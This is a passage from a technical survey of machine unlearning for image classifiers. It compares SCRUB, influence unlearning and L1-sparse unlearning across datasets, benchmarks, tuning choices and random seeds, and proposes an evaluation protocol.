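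Tai and colleagues tested whether the forget set helps to identify which weights to prune. Their method scores each group of weights higher if its gradients are large on the forget set compared with the retain set, then shrinks and prunes high-scoring groups first. They removed half the channels of ResNet-18 and made it forget a random half of CIFAR-10. With the scores, the forget error was 7.44%, close to the 7.60% of a network retrained and then pruned. When they gave every group the same score, the error was only 6.11%. L1-sparse unlearning can't compute such scores because it doesn't use the forget set.

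### Enough retained data and enough spare weights

The penalty also shrinks useful weights, so fine-tuning on the retained data has to undo the damage. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy still ended about three points below retraining, even with nine-tenths of the training data retained.

Tai and colleagues ran L1-sparse unlearning on ResNet-18, then removed half the channels and fine-tuned the network. Test accuracy was 4.9 points below that of their retrained and pruned reference when they forgot a random tenth of CIFAR-10, and 5.1 points below when they forgot half the data. Retaining much less data therefore made little difference to the gap, at least while about half the training set was left.

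In the same experiment, pruning the original model without any unlearning method gave a worryingly smaller average gap than L1-sparse unlearning followed by pruning (0.43 against 5.03 for a random tenth). These averages leave out the membership attack, and plain pruning included an extra training stage that the L1 penalty replaced. Still, pruning alone is a worthwhile baseline for a user who wants a small network. In class-wise forgetting, it even reached a forget error of 100%, so its fine-tuning evidently used only retained data.

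The network also needs spare weights. ResNet-18 clearly has them on CIFAR-10, where the retrained model lost only one to three points of test accuracy at 95% sparsity. A much smaller ResNet lost about four points at 90%, and Jia and colleagues stopped at 83% sparsity on ImageNet to protect accuracy.

### A mask that depends on the deleted data

Fine-tuning a pruned network changes the remaining weights but can't restore the removed ones. If the forgotten examples influenced which weights were pruned, the pruning mask still reflects that influence after fine-tuning.

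In *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this influence by pruning 60% of a ResNet-18's weights twice, once after training on all the data and once after training without 5% of it. Only about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped. They conclude that the pruning mask depends on the data and that people should be able to have their data's influence on it removed.

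The overlap is very low, but it may not measure the intended effect. If two masks each remove a random 60% of the weights, the second should remove about 60% of the positions removed by the first. If the 58% is a share of this kind, the masks were no more alike than random ones. Removing 5% of the data is very unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself. Small changes in the order of the data can also change the course of training, so the comparison needs a control that trains and prunes a network twice on the same data.

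Their remedy, "un-pruning", updates the mask along with the weights:

1. Give the pruned weights non-zero values again, either random ones or the values they had before training.
2. Run any unlearning method on the whole network, which is now dense.
3. Restore a fixed share of the weights to the mask, choosing those with the largest values.
4. Set the weights outside the mask back to zero and repeat from step 1.
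5. After the last round, remove the smallest weights until the network is as sparse as before.

Step 1 is necessary because most unlearning methods leave weights at zero if they start there. The values from before training worked better than random ones.

Xiao and colleagues compared the results with a network retrained on the retain set and then pruned again. The un-pruned masks were closer to this reference than the original masks were, especially when pruning removed whole channels. Un-pruning with WoodFisher took about 50 seconds, while retraining and pruning again took two to eleven hours, depending on the sparsity.

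How well it works depends heavily on the unlearning method. One of their measures is a KL divergence between the sparse weights of the two networks:

| Method | 40% sparse | 60% sparse | 95% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No un-pruning | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruning with WoodFisher | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| Un-pruning with SCRUB | 19.04 | 19.57 | 21.54 |
| Un-pruning with a Fisher-based method | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |

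By this measure, WoodFisher changed nothing and SCRUB changed very little. Even the best method's score was far from zero. For a vision transformer with 41% of its weights pruned, the un-pruned mask shared 64% of its kept weights with the reference, compared with about 59% expected by chance.

They also tried to reconstruct training images from a sparse ResNet-18. After un-pruning, the reconstructions were about 10% further from the real images. This suggests the un-pruned network held less information about its training data, but un-pruning changes the weights as well as the mask, so the mask may not be the cause.

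L1-sparse unlearning does not use a fixed mask, but the weights that its penalty brings to zero can still depend on the forgotten data. Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, and the forget set helped determine which of those were small.

Xiao and colleagues had planned to judge un-pruning by membership attacks, but the attacks' accuracy scores didn't reliably distinguish the original network from the retrained one. They trained the attacks on retained and test photographs in roughly equal numbers. For most versions of the attack, changing the ratio by up to 5% could move the score anywhere between 0 and 1. A version based only on whether the network classifies a photograph correctly scored close to chance, then jumped to 0 or 1 once the ratio passed a certain point.

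One plausible cause is that an attack with little signal does best by always guessing the larger group, so a few extra photographs in one group can reverse its answers. In Jia and colleagues' trials of random forgetting on CIFAR-10, scores from a similar attack varied by less than one point. Such an attack can therefore be stable when the ratio between the groups is fixed, but its score could still change greatly if the ratio changed slightly.

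## Setting up a fair comparison: inputs, tuning and random seeds

Before comparing the three baselines, a researcher has to decide what data each method may use, which version of the method to run, how to tune it and how many times to repeat the experiment. These choices can change a score more than switching methods would.

### What each method may use

*Deep Unlearn* gives every method the original model, the forget set, the retain set and a validation set, but no records from training. One of its 18 methods normally resets the last layers to their initial weights, but an organisation may not have saved those, so the benchmark uses new random weights instead. These conditions suit all three baselines, but real users may have less data.

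RELOAD, the method that Newatia and colleagues propose, lets an organisation delete the forget set as soon as someone asks. The organisation only has to keep the gradient of the loss on the whole training set, computed at the end of training. If L is the sum of the losses over a set of examples, then

∇L(forget set) = ∇L(all training data) − ∇L(retain set),

so the saved gradient and the retain set are enough to recover the forget gradient. RELOAD then works in three steps:

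1. Take one step of gradient ascent with the recovered gradient.
2. Give each weight the score (|forget slope| + ε) / (|total slope| + ε), where ε is a small constant, and reset the weights with the lowest scores to random values.
3. Fine-tune the network on the retain set.

It can take only one ascent step because the saved gradient is out of date once the weights change.

The same trick would work for influence unlearning. With averages instead of sums, the subtraction gives (k/N) · (average forget gradient − average retain gradient), which is the vector that influence unlearning multiplies by the inverse Hessian. An organisation that saved the average gradient could therefore run this baseline without the forget set, as long as it estimated the inverse from retained examples. SCRUB would still need the forget set because every forget update uses both networks' outputs on the forgotten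 photographs.

Keeping the gradient isn't entirely safe. Newatia and colleagues argue that attackers would struggle to reconstruct photographs from it, partly because many reconstruction methods need to know the batch size. But if only one photograph has to be forgotten, the subtraction leaves only that photograph's gradient, and the batch size is one.

*IMU* covers the opposite case, in which an organisation has the forget set but can't use the retain set for privacy, ownership or storage reasons. It runs gradient ascent on the forget set, giving more weight to the examples that influence functions estimate help the network fit that set most. To save computation, IMU estimates influence only for the last layer and computes the Hessian from the forget set.

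Without the retain set, SCRUB would lose the training that protects its accuracy, and L1-sparse unlearning would have nothing to train on. Influence unlearning would have to estimate the Hessian from the forget set, which would shorten its step along the forget gradients. If SCRUB beats IMU, part of its lead may come from the retain data, which IMU doesn't use.

The amount of retained data matters too. *LoTUS* proposes a newer method of the same name, which uses only 30% of the retain set, and gives this as the main reason the method runs faster than SCRUB. A fair test of speed would also run SCRUB on 30% of the retain set and measure how that affects its accuracy.

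### One name, several procedures

L1-sparse unlearning originally had no pruning step. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as removing the smallest weights and then fine-tuning, but its settings include a penalty strength between 0.0001 and 0.0005 and a choice of three schedules, which belong to the original version. *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) describes a combination, pruning first and then fine-tuning with a penalty.

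Pruning alone greatly raised the forget error of ordinary fine-tuning in Jia and colleagues' class-wise test, so a good score for pruning combined with the L1 penalty is little evidence that the penalty helped. Bad scores are just as hard to interpret. Naderloui and colleagues found that their L1-sparse networks classified only 45% of the most heavily memorised retained photographs correctly, compared with 96% for the retrained model. They suspected the networks' sparsity, which was about 60%, but reducing it to 7% changed the accuracy by only one or two points, so something else in the procedure is probably the cause.

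SCRUB's settings vary widely. The lowest learning rate that Naderloui and colleagues tried was 0.00005, a tenth of Kurmanji and colleagues' starting value and a fiftieth of Goel and colleagues'. They also tried one to six "maximising steps" and forget batches of 16 to 128. If a step is one pass through the forget set, 600 photographs could give anywhere from five to 228 forget updates. The student may hardly move away from the teacher if there are few updates and the learning rate is low, but it may overshoot or damage retained accuracy if both are high.

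Distillation code often also has a temperature T, which divides both networks' class scores before the softmax. SCRUB's objective as written earlier has T = 1. If the teacher gives a photograph 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, T = 4 flattens this to 0.63 and 0.37, and the largest possible gradient on the student's cat score falls from 0.9 to 0.16. Some code multiplies the loss by T² to compensate, which raises that gradient to 2.5. The forget term can therefore become about six times weaker or three times stronger, so a paper needs to report both T and the scaling.

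Even the optimiser can decide the outcome. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, ran SCRUB on CIFAR-100 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent and with a sharpness-aware optimiser, which computes each gradient at nearby weights where the loss is higher. They kept the other settings the same. Their score multiplies three factors, for retained, forgotten and test data, and equals 100% when all three accuracies match the retrained model's. They used three forget sets, which differed in how much the network's accuracy on an example depends on having trained on it:

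| Forget set | Ordinary optimiser | Sharpness-aware optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly memorised | 58.4 | 50.3 |
| Moderately memorised | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| Weakly memorised | 12.7 | 97.6 |

A retrained network still recognises most weakly memorised examples, so a score of 12.7% can't come from forgetting too little. The ordinary optimiser must have badly damaged the rest of the network. The other optimiser prevented this but did slightly worse on the other two forget sets, so testing on only one of the three could make either optimiser look better, depending on the set.

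Different methods can also have similar names. MUBox includes a method called "Second-order", which uses an inverse Hessian but comes from separate work by Warnecke and colleagues. MUBox does not include influence unlearning with WoodFisher, so the "Second-order" scores are not results for that method.

### What the MUBox platform standardises

Li and colleagues built MUBox because published results were hard to reproduce. They reviewed 49 papers on unlearning in image classification and found that 57.1% provided code, 30.6% didn't, and the rest were purely theoretical. Only 42.9% of the papers with code gave full instructions for running it.

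The platform runs 23 methods, including retraining, SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning, with shared code for the data, the networks and the scores. Most methods start from the same ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, or from a small vision transformer trained on 50 classes of TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs. The forget set can be:

- part of one class;
- a random sample from all classes;
- a whole class;
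- the examples with the lowest loss;
- the examples with the highest loss;
- examples that an attacker has corrupted.

Eleven scores cover accuracy, five versions of a membership attack, distance from the retrained weights, run time and storage.

This removes many accidental differences between papers, but some remain. Three methods run on a ResNet-18 reduced to 40% of its size because the full one takes too much computation. The tables give one number per score, without standard deviations. In class-wise forgetting, the test data still includes the forgotten class, whereas Jia and colleagues leave it out. The retrained model's test accuracy therefore drops to 84.15%, and a method that forgets nothing scores higher than retraining.

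The platform doesn't tune the methods. Li and colleagues take most settings from each original paper but chose a few themselves, such as 20 epochs for L1-sparse unlearning. After SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning were each used to make a network forget 1,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs, both networks still classified all of them correctly, while the retrained model misclassified 9.9%. SCRUB's test accuracy was 93.26%, against 93.24% for the original model, so it had apparently barely changed the model.

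The size of the forget set may be part of the reason. With Kurmanji and colleagues' settings for removing a whole class from a ResNet, SCRUB would make 20 forget updates for 5,000 photographs but only four for 1,000. On MUBox, SCRUB did completely forget a class of 5,000 photographs.

L1-sparse unlearning failed there too. Its error on the forgotten class was 3%, whereas Jia and colleagues reported 100% for the same kind of network and data. Training for twice as many epochs should have strengthened the penalty's effect, but a much lower learning rate or γ would explain the result. The gap is too large for both results to have come from the same procedure.

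### Tuning with and without the retrained model

*Deep Unlearn* gives every method the same tuning budget, which is three searches of 100 trials, each starting from a different trained network. The searches minimise

⅓|RA − RA\*| + ⅓|FA − FA\*| + ⅓|VA − VA\*| + |2a − 1|,

where RA, FA and VA are accuracy on the retain, forget and validation sets, the star marks the retrained model, and a is the accuracy of an attack that tries to tell forgotten examples from validation examples by their loss. The attack carries most of the weight. If it is right 55% of the time, it adds 0.10 to the total, as much as a 30-point error in forget accuracy.

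Three of the four terms need the retrained model, which a real user wouldn't have. The benchmark also tunes and scores each method on the same forget set. Its results therefore show roughly how well a method can do with ideal settings, and a user should expect worse. Naderloui and colleagues also tuned every baseline to match the retrained model, separately for each forget set, and admit that this might be hard in practice. In one test, they reused CIFAR-10 settings on CIFAR-100 with one fewer unlearning step. The attack then identified 24.5% of the forgotten examples while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

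The tuning score also matters. The score Tang and Khanna use keeps the sign of each difference, so a forget accuracy 20 points below the retrained model's multiplies the total by 1.2. Tuning by this score would favour forgetting too much, which is the wrong goal for privacy.

Weak tuning of the baselines can make a new method look better than it is. When Newatia and colleagues removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100, RELOAD's forget accuracy was 0.30 points from the retrained model's. The gap was 18.85 points for SCRUB, 18.77 for gradient ascent, and 18.01 for a method that fine-tunes only the last layers. Such different methods are unlikely to get such similar results unless they all left the network almost unchanged. SCRUB may only have needed a higher learning rate or more forget updates.

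A user without a retrained model can still set a target for the forget error, which is 100% for class-wise forgetting and roughly the validation error for random forgetting. They can then choose the setting that comes closest to this target among those that lower validation accuracy by no more than, say, three points.

Adding the two quantities together instead would be a mistake, because the search would then favour settings that leave the network unchanged. In Jia and colleagues' random-forgetting test, L1-sparse unlearning had a forget error 3.4 points below its test error and lost 3.2 points of test accuracy compared with retraining, for a total of 6.6. An untouched network would score about 5.6.

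### How many networks to train

Unlearning experiments have at least two sources of randomness. The training seed determines the original model's starting weights and the order of its training data. The unlearning seed determines random choices during unlearning, such as how SCRUB shuffles its batches. Many papers train one original model and run unlearning on it several times, which captures only the variation from the unlearning seed.

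Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning Using Only a Single Training Seed*, tested whether one training seed is enough to evaluate unlearning. They ran unlearning 11 times on one trained ResNet-18 and once on each of 11 separately trained ones, then compared the spread of forget and retain accuracy. They did this for three tasks based on CIFAR-100 and five methods, including the bad teacher and selective synaptic dampening.

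The two designs often gave very different results, especially for selective synaptic dampening and a variant of it. These two methods are deterministic, so repeating them on one trained network gives the same answer and makes them look perfectly reliable, but their accuracy varied widely across separately trained networks. The study ran each design only once per task and didn't include any of the three baselines. The same problem is likely to affect influence unlearning, though, because it is also deterministic once the user fixes the sample of gradients.

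Lanyon and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the variance. If Z is a score and S the training seed, then

var(Z) = var(E[Z | S]) + E[var(Z | S)].

The first term is the variation between trained networks, and the second is the average variation between unlearning runs on the same network. Experiments with one trained network do not measure the first term, but they can still overstate the total if that network's results happen to vary unusually widely between unlearning runs.

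The formula also helps decide how many networks to train. Suppose the forget error has a standard deviation of three points between trained networks and one point between unlearning runs. The standard error of the average is then:

| Trained networks | Unlearning runs on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.02 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.97 |

Ten runs on a single trained network measure only the variation between runs, so the reported standard error would be 0.32, nearly ten times too small. Running the method a second time on each of ten networks barely improves the average, but it takes little extra compute and shows how repeatable the method is.

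Ten training seeds, as in *Deep Unlearn*, are a reasonable minimum. If scores are roughly normal, a 95% confidence interval extends 0.72 standard deviations either side of the average with ten seeds, compared with 2.5 standard deviations with three seeds. *LoTUS* averages three trials with different forget sets, so small differences between methods in its tables could easily be noise.

### A protocol for one comparison

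The following plan compares SCRUB, influence unlearning, L1-sparse unlearning and plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

1. Keep the 10,000 test photographs for the final scores. Set aside 7,500 of the other 50,000 for validation and train on the remaining 42,500. (*Deep Unlearn* lists these sizes, although its text gives the validation share as 20% instead of 15%.)
2. Train ten original models with different seeds, and three more for tuning only.
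3. Give each of the ten models two tasks, forgetting a random tenth of its training data and forgetting one class. Use a new random sample and a different class for each model.
4. Retrain once for each model and task, with the original model's seed. Don't look at these networks until tuning is finished.
5. On the three tuning models, draw practice forget sets and try 30 settings per method and task. Choose between them with the forget-error target and the three-point limit above.
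6. Fix the settings and run each method twice on every model and task. For influence unlearning, draw a new sample of gradients for the second run.
7. Score the forget error, retain accuracy, test accuracy and a membership attack, and score the original model in the same way.
8. For each model, average the two runs and subtract the score of its own retrained model. Report the mean of the ten differences with a 95% interval.

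The practice forget sets matter most for L1-sparse unlearning, because tuning is the only step where it would otherwise need the real forget set. An organisation can tune on practice sets drawn from data it may keep, then use those settings for real requests after deleting the data to be forgotten.

Step 8 averages the signed differences before taking the absolute value. Even two retrained networks differ by chance, and taking absolute values first would count that variation as a failure of unlearning.

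With Jia and colleagues' times of about 43 minutes for retraining and roughly three for a fast method, the plan takes nearly three days on one graphics card:

| Stage | Runs | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original and tuning models | 13 | 9.3 |
| Retraining for both tasks | 20 | 14.3 |
| Tuning four methods on both tasks | 720 | 36 |
| Final unlearning runs | 160 | 8 |

*Deep Unlearn* uses 300 trials per method and task. Matching that would raise the tuning time to 120 hours, though influence unlearning should need less than its share of those hours because different step sizes can reuse the same update.

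The times for SCRUB are especially uncertain. On MUBox it took 3% as long as retraining, while in *LoTUS* it took 0.55 minutes to forget one CIFAR-100 class, about 14% of the four minutes that retraining took. These ratios also depend on how long the retrained model was trained, so a comparison should report minutes and epochs too.

Published run times usually leave out tuning. In this plan, the 90 tuning runs for one method and task take four and a half hours, about six times as long as retraining once. Unlearning a network of this size therefore saves time only if the same settings work for many deletion requests.

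## How results differ across datasets, models and forget sets

The same unlearning method can come close to retraining on one data set and do almost nothing on another. Much of this difference depends on the generalisation gap, meaning how much better a network does on its training data than on new data. In random forgetting, a retrained network does about as well on the forgotten photographs as on new ones, so unlearning has to raise the forget error by roughly this gap.

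The papers that introduced SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning did not test each other's methods. Most later papers include only two of the three baselines. Scores from different papers are rarely comparable because the settings, original networks and attacks differ.

### Small and large generalisation gaps

Jia and colleagues tested random forgetting with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of digits from photographs of house numbers. The forget set was a tenth of the training data each time. The forget errors, with the error on retained photographs in brackets, were (in per cent):

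| Model | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 4.89 (0.00) | 5.41 (0.00) | 24.76 (0.02) |
| L1-sparse unlearning | 4.06 (0.04) | 5.35 (2.61) | 20.77 (1.74) |
| Fine-tuning | 2.28 (0.29) | 6.83 (3.39) | 0.78 (0.07) |
| Influence unlearning | 3.48 (3.70) | 2.03 (1.74) | 1.53 (0.99) |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the network generalises well enough to classify about 95% of the forget set correctly without having trained on it. An unlearning method therefore has little to change, and even a poor one ends up within a few points of retraining. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many photographs per class as CIFAR-10, so the network memorises many that it couldn't otherwise classify. A method has to undo that memorisation for about a quarter of the forget set.

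L1-sparse unlearning achieved most of this on CIFAR-100. Its forget error was almost eight percentage points below its test error of 28.5%, so the network still classified the forgotten photographs correctly more often than new ones. The retrained model's two errors were within one point of each other.

Influence unlearning did worse than its forget errors suggest. On SVHN, its forget error of 3.48% was fairly close to the retrained model's 4.89%, but it also misclassified 3.70% of the retained photographs, so it had damaged the network without forgetting the forget set in particular. On CIFAR-100, it barely raised the error on either set. That fits the weakness of the empirical Fisher on memorised data, where the gradients of the examples to be forgotten are close to zero.

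The average gap to retraining, calculated from the same experiments, gives the methods the same order on all three data sets (in percentage points):

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1-sparse unlearning | 1.3 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.8 |
| Influence unlearning | 3.8 | 4.1 | 17.5 |

Without any unlearning, the network would have an average gap of at most about 18.6 on CIFAR-100, so influence unlearning was hardly better than doing nothing. CIFAR-100 also separates the methods much more clearly than the other two data sets, so it is probably a better choice than CIFAR-10 for a researcher who can test random forgetting on only one data set.

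These columns differ in more than the data set, however, because Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate of fine-tuning separately for each data set and network. This may explain fine-tuning's odd results. On CIFAR-10, it overshot the target and lost 4.3 points of test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it forgot almost nothing and ended with slightly better test accuracy than retraining. With VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, its forget error was only 0.86%, compared with 7.13% for retraining, although the data was the same as for ResNet-18 and the generalisation gap was similar. A low learning rate would produce this pattern.

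### Forgetting a whole class

In class-wise forgetting, the forget error should be 100% whatever the generalisation gap. Jia and colleagues' forget errors with ResNet-18 were (in per cent):

| Data set | Fine-tuning | Influence unlearning | L1-sparse unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 11.5 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 22.5 | 87.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.0 | 84.1 | 93.1 |
| ImageNet | 63.6 | 43.4 | 99.9 |

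L1-sparse unlearning gave good results on all four datasets. It lowered test accuracy by about three percentage points on CIFAR-100 and one and a half on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and did not lower it on SVHN. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it took 2.9 hours, compared with 26.2 hours for retraining.

Influence unlearning got worse as the number of classes grew. The ImageNet result is weaker than it looks, because even the retrained network misclassified 28% of the photographs it was retrained on. If the original network misclassified about the same share of the class to be forgotten, influence unlearning raised the error on that class by only about 15 percentage points.

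Vanishing gradients are an unlikely cause here, since the network hadn't fitted its training data. One possible cause is that the formula scales the update by the forgotten share of the data, which is a tenth for a CIFAR-10 class and a thousandth for an ImageNet class. The step size α can make up for this, but a value that works on CIFAR-10 would be far too small on ImageNet. Removing every example of a class also requires a large change to the weights that recognise it, even if the class is a small share of the data, so the linear estimate is likely to fall short.

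### All three baselines in one experiment

*Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind MUBox) is one of the few papers to compare all three baselines on the same networks. Its own method, GSUO, gives each forgotten photograph target probabilities that depend on how confident the original network was about it. The paper doesn't specify whether its version of influence unlearning uses WoodFisher.

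For random forgetting, they removed about a tenth of the training data. ViT in the table is a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to combine. The forget errors, again with the retain errors in brackets, were (in per cent):

| Data and network | Original | Retrained | SCRUB | Influence unlearning | L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1.7 (1.7) | 18.8 (1.4) | 10.5 (6.1) | 14.6 (15.0) | 13.5 (3.8) |
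| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 0.6 (0.5) | 41.3 (0.5) | 7.0 (0.1) | 0.6 (0.5) | 3.1 (0.2) |
| CIFAR-100, ViT | 1.8 (2.0) | 9.2 (2.7) | 0.8 (0.2) | 2.0 (2.2) | 3.9 (3.3) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.6 (0.6) | 21.6 (0.1) | 0.9 (0.2) | 0.7 (0.6) | 1.3 (0.4) |

No baseline came close to retraining on any of the four. L1-sparse unlearning did best on CIFAR-10, where its forget error rose far more than its retain error. SCRUB did best on CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, but still closed only about a sixth of the gap to retraining. Influence unlearning either left the network as it was or, on CIFAR-10, made it perform about equally badly on all the data, with test accuracy falling from 80.8% to 71.2%.

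The CIFAR-10 results also show that tasks on the same data set can differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues and Jia and colleagues both removed a random tenth of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18, but the retrained network's forget error was 18.8% for Li and colleagues and 5.4% for Jia and colleagues. Li and colleagues used the standard ResNet-18, pretrained on ImageNet. Its first layers shrink the image heavily, which probably hurts accuracy on photographs only 32 pixels wide, and its test accuracy was only about 81%. To match retraining, an unlearning method therefore had to raise the forget error about three times as far as in Jia and colleagues' test.

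On CIFAR-100, L1-sparse unlearning covered more than four-fifths of the distance to retraining in Jia and colleagues' experiment but less than a tenth in Li and colleagues' experiment with VGG-16. In the VGG-16 experiment, retain and test accuracy were slightly better than before unlearning, so the penalty can't have had much effect. A stronger penalty or a higher learning rate might have given a very different result.

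Speed varied just as much. With VGG-16, influence unlearning took 372 seconds and retraining took 366. With ViT, influence unlearning took 3,287 seconds, SCRUB took 740 and retraining took 421. Li and colleagues started from pretrained networks, so "retraining" presumably meant only repeating the fine-tuning. When a model has been fine-tuned from a pretrained network, it makes sense to time retraining first, since an approximate method may be unnecessary.

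Pretraining also raises a problem with using the retrained network as the reference. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet. If the ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet first, as pretrained versions usually are, that data probably included many of the forgotten photographs at full size. Repeating only the fine-tuning would not remove their influence, so the retrained network would be the wrong target for a real deletion request.

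The baselines did much better at forgetting whole classes. Li and colleagues had a VGG-11 forget one of ten celebrities in Lacuna-10, a small collection of face photographs:

| Method | Forget error (%) | Test accuracy on the other nine (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.3 | 87.7 | – |
| Retrained model | 100.0 | 82.7 | 396.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 86.8 | 51.0 |
| SCRUB | 99.2 | 89.8 | 90.8 |
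| L1-sparse unlearning | 100.0 | 76.0 | 51.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.3 | 79.7 | 2.0 |

SCRUB forgot the celebrity almost completely and had the best accuracy on the other celebrities. L1-sparse unlearning lost nearly 12 points, possibly because a few thousand retained photographs are too few to repair the damage from the penalty. But it also fell 7.5 points behind retraining when an All-CNN forgot a CIFAR-10 class, even though each remaining class had about nine times as many photographs. The penalty may simply have been too strong in both cases.

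Plain fine-tuning already reached a forget error of 100% in these experiments, so adding the L1 penalty could only do harm. In Jia and colleagues' experiment, the fine-tuned model still recognized most images from the CIFAR-10 class it was meant to forget, and the penalty was essential. A user can find out which case applies by running fine-tuning with a few learning rates before adding the penalty.

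Li and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 classes list the same SCRUB accuracies for All-CNN and ResNet-18, and the same running time of 146.05 seconds, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. Their accuracy tables also give no standard deviations.

### Common classes, rare classes and pairs

Real data sets rarely have the same number of examples in every class. Li and colleagues built an uneven version of CIFAR-10 in which the number of photographs falls exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. They then had the network forget either a common class or a rare one. The table gives the forget error, followed by the accuracy on test photographs of the remaining classes (both in per cent):

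| Method | Common class: forget error | Common class: accuracy on the rest | Rare class: forget error | Rare class: accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.5 | 44.5 | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| Retrained model | 100.0 | 64.0 | 100.0 | 73.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 57.6 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| SCRUB | 97.6 | 65.8 | 84.8 | 70.6 |
| Influence unlearning | 76.8 | 44.4 | 100.0 | 62.2 |
| L1-sparse unlearning | 100.0 | 44.8 | 100.0 | 73.4 |

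SCRUB was better at forgetting the common class, and the other two baselines were better at forgetting the rare one. This fits how the methods work. A rare class fills only a few batches, so SCRUB makes few forget updates in each epoch. Influence unlearning assumes a small change to the training data, which is more realistic for a rare class. L1-sparse unlearning needs enough retained data to repair the network, and forgetting a common class leaves much less of it.

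These are single results without error bars, so the explanation is only a plausible reading. It also doesn't explain another of their experiments, in which SCRUB removed two CIFAR-10 classes, cats and deer, from an All-CNN. Error on test photographs of the forgotten classes was 99.8% when SCRUB removed only deer but 78.4% when it removed both, although the forget set was then twice as large. Accuracy on the other eight classes was 92.3%, compared with 89.9% for retraining, so there was room for more forget epochs and the run may have stopped too early.

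Influence unlearning also did worse on the pair of classes, where its error fell from 86.9% to 65.5%, as expected from a method that assumes a small change. L1-sparse unlearning and fine-tuning forgot both classes completely.

### How many random examples to forget

*Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* varies the size of a random forget set for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Of the three baselines, it includes only L1-sparse unlearning. The forget sets contained 1%, 10% and 50% of a pool of 45,000 photographs. A further 10% of the pool went to the paper's own method as unseen examples, so the retain sets had about 40,000, 36,000 and 18,000 photographs. The errors, averaged over three runs, were (in per cent):

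| Share forgotten | Forget error: retrained | Forget error: fine-tuning | Forget error: L1-sparse | Test error: retrained | Test error: L1-sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| 50% | 9.1 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 11.2 |

The retrained network that unlearning aims to match changes with the size of the forget set. When retrained on only 18,000 photographs, it generalises less well, so it misclassifies more of the forgotten ones. L1-sparse unlearning also has less data to work with, but it starts from a network trained on the full dataset. The gap by which its test accuracy trails the retrained network's therefore shrank from 3.4 points to 1.5 as the forget set grew.

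A smaller gap in test accuracy can be a sign of incomplete forgetting, because some of what the network learned from the forgotten photographs may still be helping it on the test. In all three cases, L1-sparse unlearning left the forget error 2.5 to 4 points below the test error, while the retrained model's two errors were within 0.6 points of each other. At 1%, the forget error almost matched the retrained model's, but the network still had a lower error rate on the forgotten photographs than on new ones.

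The L1 penalty helped very little here. The average gap to retraining, which this paper measures with a stronger attack, was 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 points for L1-sparse unlearning and 2.9, 2.8 and 2.4 for plain fine-tuning. With standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.5 and only three runs, these differences could easily be noise. In Jia and colleagues' experiment with a random tenth as the forget set, the penalty's advantage was more than a point.

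Small forget sets are also harder to score. A forget set of 1% of the pool has only 450 photographs. If the true error is 5.8%, sampling alone gives the measured error a standard deviation of √(0.058 · 0.942 / 450), or about 1.1 points. The retrained models varied by 1.2 points between runs, so this test is too noisy to show whether a method matches the target exactly or misses it by half a point.

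### How strongly the network memorised the forget set

Forget sets of the same size can differ greatly in difficulty. Feldman and Zhang measure how strongly a network memorises example i by comparing many networks that trained with it and many that trained without it:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i].

A photograph's memorisation score is 0.7 if every network that trained on it classifies it correctly but only 30% of the others do. The average score over a random sample of the training data is roughly the generalisation gap, since it compares accuracy on photographs used in training with accuracy on the same photographs when they are left out. Results for random forgetting therefore differ between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 largely because average memorisation differs.

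Tang and Khanna used these scores to build their three forget sets for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, each with about 5% of the training data. The results with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, on their score where 100% means matching retraining, were:

| Forget set | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | L1-sparse unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly memorised | 78.3 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Moderately memorised | 83.3 | 76.1 | 68.7 |
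| Weakly memorised | 83.7 | 12.7 | 54.0 |

Both SCRUB and L1-sparse unlearning did worst on weakly memorised photographs, even though almost nothing has to change to forget them, so they must have damaged accuracy on the retained and test data.

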